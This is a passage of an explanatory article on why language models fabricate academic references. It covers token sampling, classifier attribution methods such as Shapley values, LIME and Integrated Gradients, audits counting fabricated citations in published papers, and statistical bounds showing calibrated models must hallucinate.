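# Explaining fabricated references and other text written by language models: why explanation methods built for classifiers fall short

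## How a language model writes a reference, and how classifier predictions are explained

A fabricated reference is a citation, written by a language model, to a work that does not exist. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by choosing one piece after another. When a user asks for literature on a topic, the model sometimes produces a fabricated reference with authors, a title, a journal, a year and an identifier, all in the correct format. Researchers treat this as one kind of hallucination, the usual word for plausible but false text from a language model. Errors in citing a real work, such as a misspelt author or the wrong volume number, are a different fault.

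A reader who finds such a reference will want to know why the model wrote it. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to answer such questions, and most of its tools come from work on classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a few categories. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, noted that explanation methods had dealt mostly with classification and regression (predicting a number), and that generative models would need completely new ones. Judging whether new methods are needed requires knowing how a language model produces text and what an explanation of a classifier computes.

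### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each position, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

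*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible next tokens. After "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which normalize to probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

So far there is a distribution but no word. Choosing the word is a separate step, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. "Cat" is the likeliest hit, but about one throw in three lands elsewhere. Greedy decoding skips the dart and always takes the longest piece. Other settings reshape the line before the throw:

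- Temperature divides the logits by a chosen number before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "cat" rises to about 0.86; at 2 it falls to about 0.50.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
- Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold such as 0.9.

Truncation matters because the chance of sampling at least one implausible token grows with the length of the text. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and all the text after it will depend on it.

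Whatever the setting, the chosen token joins the input and the network runs again. The tokens already written make up the generated prefix. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer y. The probability of the whole answer is then a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

or, more compactly, the product over t of p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). This is the chain rule of probability, and it involves no approximation. It also means that each generated token is both an output and an input, as Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, observes.

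### An invented reference

Suppose a user asks a model for a study on whether afternoon naps help adults remember new vocabulary, and the answer contains the reference below. The reference, including its authors and journal, is made up for this example.

> Lindqvist, M., and Oyelaran, T. (2017). Afternoon naps and vocabulary retention in adult learners. *Journal of Applied Sleep Science*. DOI 10.5555/jass.2017.0312

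Every field in the reference looks right. The surnames are plausible for a paper's authors, and the title phrases the user's topic the way a paper title would. The journal name and the year, 2017, are also plausible. The DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that publishers register for an article) starts with "10.", followed by a publisher's number, a slash, and a suffix made from the journal's initials and the year.

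The initials and year in the DOI match the rest of the reference because the journal and year are already in the generated prefix when the model reaches the DOI, so tokens that agree with them are the likely continuation. This match can reassure people because it looks like the mark of a real record, but the fields can fit together whether or not the paper exists.

A reference is real only if a single article matches all five fields, and that is a fact about publishers' records. There may well be a researcher called Lindqvist, and there are certainly papers on naps and memory, but nothing in the product above represents whether one article matches every field. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives these authors a probability of 0.02, the year 0.2, the title 0.05, the journal 0.3 and the DOI 0.001, each given everything before it. The product is 6 in 100 million. Such a low probability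 is not a sign of fabrication, since a correct reference to an obscure paper is also a long chain of tokens and can be just as improbable. Sampling a different first surname would have led to a different reference, probably just as tidy.

Aboulalaâ writes that high probability "means typical, not correct", and that no term in the training objective refers to the world. Even with such an objective, the network's internal activations may differ between real titles and invented ones, and researchers have run experiments to test whether they do.

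### With and without documents

In the example, the model used closed-book generation, meaning it had only the prompt and its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test of this, which turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in …", and checked how highly the model ranked the right word.

How much a model can recall this way depends heavily on the facts in question. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave four open-weight models only the question. They answered 73.0% to 92.8% correctly on CounterFact, a benchmark of simple facts about named subjects, and 39.4% to 61.2% on ConflictBank, a harder benchmark.

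The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it writes. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) studied how to train more facts into a model's weights and concluded that a substantial gap remained between answers from the weights alone and answers with retrieval.

But retrieval does not guarantee that the text comes from the documents. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that models had answered using retrieved passages, replaced a value such as a date throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeats the original date must have it from memory, since the passages no longer contain it. Across six small open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89%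 to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. The rates depend on the test itself. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The results still show clearly enough that a model can cite a real document for a claim that did not come from it, whereas in the nap example the document does not exist.

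### Explaining a refused loan

Lending is a traditional example for explaining classifiers, because banks have a legal duty to tell customers why they refused a loan, as Longo and colleagues point out. A bank might use a model that scores applicants out of 100 from their income, existing debt and missed payments in the past year, and lend to those who score 50 or above. A typical applicant earns 35,000, owes 5,000, has missed no payments and scores 60. Another earns 48,000, owes 20,000, has missed two payments and scores 44, so the bank refuses the loan.

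A feature attribution gives each of the three features a share of the difference between 60 and 44. It is a post-hoc explanation, one that somebody computes after the fact for a model not designed to explain itself. The typical applicant serves as the baseline, the stand-in for an absent feature. To find the shares, one runs the model on every mixture of the two people:

| Features set to the applicant's own values | Score |
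|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Income | 70 |
| Debt | 52 |
| Missed payments | 48 |
| Income and debt | 66 |
| Income and missed payments | 58 |
| Debt and missed payments | 30 |
| All three | 44 |

The difficulty is that the features interact. Two missed payments cost 12 points for somebody with ordinary debt (60 to 48) and 22 points for somebody with high debt (52 to 30). So which is the effect of missed payments? The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, averages over every order in which the features could arrive. With three features there are six orders:

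| Order of arrival | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | +10 | −4 | −22 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | +10 | −14 | −12 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | +14 | −8 | −22 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | +14 | −8 | −22 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | +10 | −14 | −12 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | +14 | −18 | −12 |
| Average | +12 | −11 | −17 |

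The three averages add up to −16, exactly the change from 60 to 44. Missed payments contributed most to the drop, followed by debt, and the good income offset part of it.

The general formula groups the orders by which features have already arrived. For d features, with v(S) the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values, the share of feature i is the sum, over all sets S that leave i out, of

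|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the score gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their shares. The drawback is that the number of mixtures needed doubles with each new feature, reaching about a million for twenty features.

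Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into SHAP, a widely used family of methods that estimate Shapley values without running the model on every mixture. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction instead of its prediction for one typical applicant, and when a feature is absent, it averages over the values that feature might have taken.

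The choice of baseline changes the explanation. Suppose the bank compares the same applicant with somebody who also owes 20,000 but is otherwise typical, and so scores 52. Debt now gets a share of zero, because both people owe the same amount. Income gets +14 and missed payments get −22, even though the model and the applicant's score of 44 have not changed.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes another method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME switches off random subsets of the input's features, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the inputs closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and for text each one corresponds to the presence or absence of a word.

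Integrated Gradients needs a model with derivatives, such as a neural network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x and add up, for each feature, how steeply the output changes with that feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

The shares again add up to f(x) − f(x′). The baseline x′ can be a black picture for images, and for text it can be a row of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation.

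These methods deserve their popularity. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", a flaw that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Explanation methods can also disagree without either being wrong. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it is always the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers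 "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey report that a comparison of six methods on real tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

For all their differences, the methods take the same things for granted:

- There is one fixed input. The applicant's three values are all in place before the model runs.
- The output is a single number, such as a credit score or the probability of one class.
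- The alternatives are known in advance. The bank lends or refuses, and a post belongs to one group or the other, so "why this?" has an obvious "rather than that".
- "Absent" means something. Somebody has to say what a missing income or a missing word amounts to, and the answer has to make sense to the model.

The last of these is questionable even for classifiers. For example, if income and debt always rise together, some of the mixtures in the first table describe people who do not exist. For text, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens, average word representations and random text as possible baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

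### Three things called attribution

So far, "attribution" has meant dividing an output among the features of the input. Writers on language models also use the word in two other senses, and confusing these senses is harmful when explaining a fabricated reference.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate two meanings of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports what the model wrote, as a citation should. Contributive attribution, or training-data attribution, finds the training documents that influenced the model to write it. In their scheme, one picks a stretch of the output, then a collection of sources to search, then a test that scores each source against the stretch. The test for a citation might be whether the source implies the claim, while the test for training data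 must measure influence, such as whether the output would have changed without that document. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) attempts contributive attribution for freely generated text.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses a broader definition that covers input features, training samples and the model's own parameters.

The different meanings of "attribution" lead to different results for the nap reference. Feature attribution would score the words of the prompt, and perhaps the words already written, for their influence on a token such as "2017". Training-data attribution would look for the documents that made "Lindqvist" or "vocabulary retention" likely. Both can return an answer because the text did have causes. Attribution to a cited source returns nothing because the cited article does not exist. This shows that the reference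 is false, but not where it came from. Worledge and colleagues likewise argue that, in general, checking an output against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone achieve their goal.

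Income raised the refused applicant's score by 12 points, so the bank would be wrong to tell the applicant "your income is too low", though many people would believe it. A language model's explanation that it remembers the Lindqvist paper from the literature on sleep is equally believable and also false, because no such paper exists.

Citations can fail in the same way. Abbas and colleagues count a citation as correct if the passage supports the claim, and as faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim. They ran a tool that automatically checks whether a passage supports a claim on their models' answers, and it did no better than chance at telling which claims came from memory and which came from the passages.

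Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can rate only how plausible an explanation is, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because anybody who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) criticized research on explanations that language models write themselves for putting too much weight on plausibility and having no agreed measure of faithfulness.

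A common test of faithfulness, called erasure, is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes as expected. With the typical applicant as the baseline, setting missed payments back to zero raises the refused applicant's score from 44 to 66, and setting debt back to 5,000 raises it from 44 to 58. These increases of 22 and 14 points put the two features in the same order as their Shapley values of 17 and 11. The figures differ because erasure measures each feature's effect with the other two unchanged, while the Shapley value averages over all the mixtures. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than the model will pass such tests on every input. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree, so that researchers can judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for certain kinds of input.

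## Counts of fabricated references in experiments and published papers

Researchers count fabricated references either in experiments, where they ask models for references and look up each one, or in the reference lists of published papers. In the experiments, the share of references that don't exist ranges from under 10% to more than 98%, depending on the model and the test. In published papers, the share is usually below 1%. It can be lower there because most references in papers never came from a model, and authors can catch some of the fabricated ones that did.

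### Asking models for references

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) describes an early experiment in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews on 42 topics. Walters and Wilder looked up all 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

The rate of fabrication depends on the topic as well as the model. Linardon and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for references on mental disorders, some better known to the public than others. According to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 6% of the references on major depressive disorder were fabricated, compared with 28% to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

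Naser's own experiment covered ten small and mid-sized models and four academic fields. Software searched three databases for each reference and scored the best match out of 100, based mostly on the title but also on the authors and year. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated. The hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of those "hallucinated" references were probably real. Of these references, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 references in that band, it classified 71 as genuine. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the range of rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and more than halves the rate for seven of the ten models. Fabrication was probably also underestimated in some cases, because some prompts gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. That would explain why the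 rates for open-ended requests, 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for influential ones, are higher than the overall rate of about 42%.

Naser also included a control condition that didn't ask for references. Its instructions, printed in the appendix, told the models not to cite any papers, and they gave no references in 3,030 answers. Naser concluded that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction, not what they would do without it.

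In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 subfields of computer science. They counted a reference as fabricated if their searches found no title more than 90% similar to the one given. Of the 331,809 references they could read, they counted 50.3% as fabricated, with rates from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Asking for a fixed number of references may lead a model to keep listing them after it has run out of papers it can recall, and Xu and colleagues warn that their rates may not match ordinary use.

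The two experiments give different results about which models are reliable. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 14% of its references in the *GhostCite* test and 29% in Naser's. GPT-5 fabricated 51% in the *GhostCite* test, while the smaller GPT-5-mini performed best in Naser's. A fabrication rate therefore depends on the prompts and the matching rule as well as the model, and is weak evidence about the model alone.

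Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, used a task closer to the way people write. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. Any real paper counted as real, whether or not it was the one they had removed. The 24,518 responses broke down as follows:

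| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| No such paper in four databases | 55.4% |
| Real paper with a working identifier | 30.9% |
| Real paper without a working identifier | 12.0% |
| The model declined | 1.7% |

Even the references with a working identifier often had errors in other fields. Nearly half had an incorrect author list, typically the right first author followed by invented coauthors. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field the researchers checked.

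In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a published fabrication, so they could check whether models would produce it again. The models rarely repeated these fabrications. The titles the models produced had an average similarity of 0.34 to the old ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

### Newer models, refusals and search

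Five of the 26 models came out in 2026. They fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every field right in 31.8%, which is better than the group as a whole but still poor. Newer models also have more recent training data, so the improvement may come from training on more of the literature.

Across all 26 models, fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Ministral 3B, a small model, had the highest rate. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, but it declined 52.1% of the requests and had a rate of 21.3% among those it answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, almost always answered and had a rate of 13.0%. Which of the two Claude models did better depends on whether a refusal counts as a success. I think it often should, since a user who gets no reference can search for one, but a single fabrication rate doesn't show how refusals were counted.

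All these models worked without web search. When Xu and colleagues also tested them with search and step-by-step reasoning turned on, the average rate rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence about search because they reached the models through an outside service whose settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

Results look better for the version of ChatGPT that ordinary users get by default. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested this version on questions from orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated. Fewer than half of all the references were entirely correct. The topics, prompts and product's tools all differ from those in the other tests, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from search.

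In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) repeatedly tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce a completely fabricated reference. They never succeeded, but they kept getting references with extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. They expect complete fabrications to disappear as models improve. Without search, the 2026 models in the biomedical test still produced them.

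### Auditing published papers

Topaz's group audited biomedical papers for fabricated references and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the audit covered 2,471,758 papers that appeared in the open-access part of the PubMed Central archive between January 2023 and February 2026. The group checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier. They classed a reference as an error if the work was real but the identifier was wrong, and as fabricated if the work was found in none of four databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

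News reports of the audit mix two measures. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which rose tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. The widely quoted twelvefold increase refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* puts at about 4 in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Both rates are per paper. Of all the references checked over the whole period, about 1 in 24,000 was fabricated.

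Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one had 18 out of 30, according to a statement by the University of Eastern Finland, whose researchers took part in the audit. The auditors could not determine how any of the fabricated references came about. They mention language models and paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers for sale, as possible causes.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint archives: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They narrowed down the suspicious references in steps:

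1. They searched two large databases for each title, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, leaving 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, leaving 1.54%.
4. They looked up what was left in Google Scholar. A title that several papers cited counted as real even if nobody could find the work, so a fabrication that had spread from paper to paper would pass.

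Some real references remain unmatched after all four steps because their titles are garbled or the databases have gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any individual reference as fabricated. The unmatched share was steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the increase above it. By August 2025 the increase was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds mostly social science papers.

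This is the source of the figure of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, which is an estimate and not a list of identified fakes. It assumes that the trend up to August continued through December. The increase would also include the effects of anything else that changed after 2022. But it was larger in arXiv subfields that used language models more (a correlation of 0.44) and in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing, so models probably account for much of it.

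Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* group skipped 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier, and invented papers have no genuine identifier. The group also measured how many of its flags were correct but not how many fabrications it missed, so I would treat its count as a minimum.

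Counts of fabricated references in conference papers depend on how strictly researchers define a fabrication. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers from a leading AI conference and listed 100 references they judged to be fabricated, from about 50 of the papers. They work for GPTZero, which sells the software they used. Goldman (2026) explains in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the software flags any reference that it cannot find or that only partly matches a real work, and an employee then checks each flag.

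The list therefore includes more than works that do not exist. One entry gives the title of a real paper on web agents but lists John Doe and Jane Smith as its authors. Another lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". The conference's board replied that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That could explain the first entry, but it is unlikely to explain the ones where neither the title nor the authors match anything.

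Bienz and colleagues took more care to exclude typing errors. They compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing, ignored misspellings and a few missing words, and looked by hand for each suspicious cited paper where it was supposed to be. They found no cases in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. Their count includes real papers with rephrased titles and papers that do not exist. It cannot prove that a model wrote any of these references, but ordinary carelessness is a poor explanation because they found no cases in 2021.

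### False alarms

Fabricated references are rare in published papers, which makes them hard to count. Suppose 14 references in 10,000 are fabricated, and a checker wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. In a sample of 10,000, it will flag about 100 real references and at most 14 fabricated ones. In an experiment where half the references are fabricated, about 99% of the same checker's flags would be correct, provided it caught most of the fabricated references.

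Xu and colleagues ran into this with their own software. When they checked a sample of 400 references from their experiment that it had flagged, 392 were indeed fabricated. They then ran it on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences, where it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand:

| What the flagged reference was | Number |
|---|---|
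| A real academic work | 1,301 |
| A website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 |
| A real work cited with serious errors | 136 |
| Untraceable | 603 |

After a month of checking, fewer than a quarter of the flagged references remained untraceable. Had the audit counted every flag, it would have overstated the problem fourfold.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported in January that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew this result in a new version published in November, after a reader asked about the figures.

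The first version extracted references from PDF files, and the extraction often lost spaces. If the word "URL" had followed the nap paper's DOI, 10.5555/jass.2017.0312, the software could have read "10.5555/jass.2017.0312URL", failed to find it, and recorded the identifier as invented. Such errors affected 116 of the 154 references that the first version classed as broken links. The software also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

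For the new version, İlter checked all 939 references flagged in the first version against the source files used to typeset the papers. Of these, 208 matched no reference there and were probably scraps of tables and captions. The other 731 matched one, and none was fabricated.

The survey papers did contain fabricated references, though, and the first version had missed all of them. İlter found 13 among 9,012 references that could be checked, or 0.14%. Of these, 11 were in two papers, and nine were in papers from which the first version had extracted nothing.

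The improved software still misclassified many references. It flagged 49 as likely fabrications, but only five were. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because they closely resembled real works, and İlter recognized them only by reading the entries. No second person checked these judgments, and many rest on İlter's own knowledge of the literature, so the count of 13 could be slightly off. But even if the four references İlter could not resolve were all fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19%.

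The audits are hard to compare, since they differ in what they count and in what they divide it by:

| Audit | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet*, biomedical papers | Work found in none of four databases, among references with a PubMed identifier | 1 in 277 papers, early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues, four archives | Increase in unmatched titles since 2022 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
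| Xu and colleagues, AI and security conferences | Untraceable after a search by hand | 0.86% of papers, 2020–2025 |
| Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS | No match, or a partial match that an employee judged to be a hallucination | About 1.1% of papers, 2025 |
| Bienz and colleagues, computing conferences | Title missing from the cited place, or rephrased | 3.7% of papers, 2025 |
| İlter, survey papers | No work with this title and these authors | 0.14% of references, 2025–2026 |

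### What the fabrications have in common

The exact rates are uncertain, but some patterns recur across these studies, and an explanation of fabricated references should account for them.

Many fabricated references contain real parts. İlter calls these "chimeric" references and found nine among the 13. One cites a real method, REPE, but gives the wrong title, authors and conference, along with a DOI in the right format for that conference. Another cites the paper Self-Refine under its correct arXiv identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looked up that identifier would find a real paper on the right subject.

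The author names in fabricated references are partly real and partly invented. Zhao and colleagues found that these names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher. To avoid confusing people who share a name, they accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's work. The matched researchers were prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the people credited in real references from the same month and field. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names.

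This tendency to credit prominent researchers may have little to do with fabrication. The real references in the same papers also favored them, though the evidence for this was weaker. Naser likewise found that the real papers models named had a median of between 359 and more than 1,100 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. Models seem to favor well-known names whether or not the paper exists, so explaining why a model chose a name does not necessarily explain why it fabricated the reference.

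Fabrication is more common where the literature is newer or less familiar. In the *GhostCite* experiment, the average fabrication rate ranged from 28.8% for research on language and computation to 80.2% for digital libraries. The rate also rose with the publication year the model gave, from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. For some of the models, the training data ended before or during 2025, so it could have included few papers from that year. All ten models in Naser's study also did worse when asked for recent papers than for influential ones. These results are consistent with the idea that models fabricate when their training data mentions a paper rarely or never, but none of the studies examined the training data.

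Fabricated references also vary more between runs than real ones. Xu and colleagues repeated their requests and measured how often titles recurred, on a scale where 0 means every title was different. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for fabricated ones.

Language models occasionally build fabricated references from papers in the prompt. Every reference that Grok 4 gave for the field of artificial intelligence was fabricated, and Xu and colleagues found that most combined parts of the example papers in their prompt. This is unusual, since a request for literature normally contains a topic and no papers.

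### From a rate to a single reference

When a published paper contains a faulty reference, it is often unclear whether a model was involved. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference. They searched the conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper, but the citation appeared before ChatGPT was released. They also found 16 papers that cite the well-known work AugMix under the same wrong title, and traced the probable source to a "cite" button on a website.

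In the experiments, researchers at least know that a model wrote the reference, but they report averages over thousands of responses. If a model fabricates 55% of its references on the topic of the nap paper, that paper has about a 55% chance of being fake. We can't tell from that rate why the model wrote "Lindqvist" rather than another surname, or why it produced a reference instead of declining.

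## Statistical theory: why models produce false but plausible references

Researchers have proved that even a model trained only on accurate text should write falsehoods at a certain rate. False references in the training text could also lead a model to write false ones. The proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It is hard to apply to references.

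### Facts seen only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) study arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about what somebody ate for lunch, where and why. Their result does not cover arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn.

Suppose the training text contains ten sentences about lunches. A president's lunch appears four times, an actor's three times, and the lunches of three private people once each. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, predicts how often the next such sentence will report a lunch that is not among these five. It is the share of sentences whose fact appears exactly once, here 3 in 10. This works because, if we remove one of the ten sentences at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine do not contain its fact.

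A model that predicts well should therefore assign about 30% of its probability to lunches that are not in its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods when the model generates sentences about lunch.

The argument assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala group statements that a language model writes with similar probability, and compare each group's total probability with how often its statements occur in real text. This is a weak requirement, because a calibrated model could still predict the president's lunch badly. For example, it could give each of the five known lunches 14% and spread the other 30% evenly over every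 other conceivable lunch.

A model that only ever repeated the five known lunches would never hallucinate. But it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up 70% of future text, so its miscalibration would be 0.3. The full result allows for this:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

M is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, r is the number of facts divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, n is the number of training documents, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million documents, a million falsehoods for each fact and δ = 0.01, the last two terms of the bound are 0.0003 and 0.006. If M is 0.30 and miscalibration is 0.05, the model must hallucinate at least 24% of the time.

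For simplicity, the proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that there are no prompts, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple language models that predict each item from the one before. They trained the models on lists of facts about films and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay below that share. In larger models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples worsened calibration and cut hallucination by up to 40%. The journal lists the study's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and employers match those of Kalai and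 Vempala, so the review may not have been independent of the theory.

### Using the model as a judge

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to all kinds of errors, and to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They compare writing a statement with judging whether a finished statement is valid. In their hypothetical test, half the statements come from accurate text and half are picked at random from all plausible errors.

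Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E plausible errors, one counts a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − c.

V is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap, c, compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold with those statements' share of real text.

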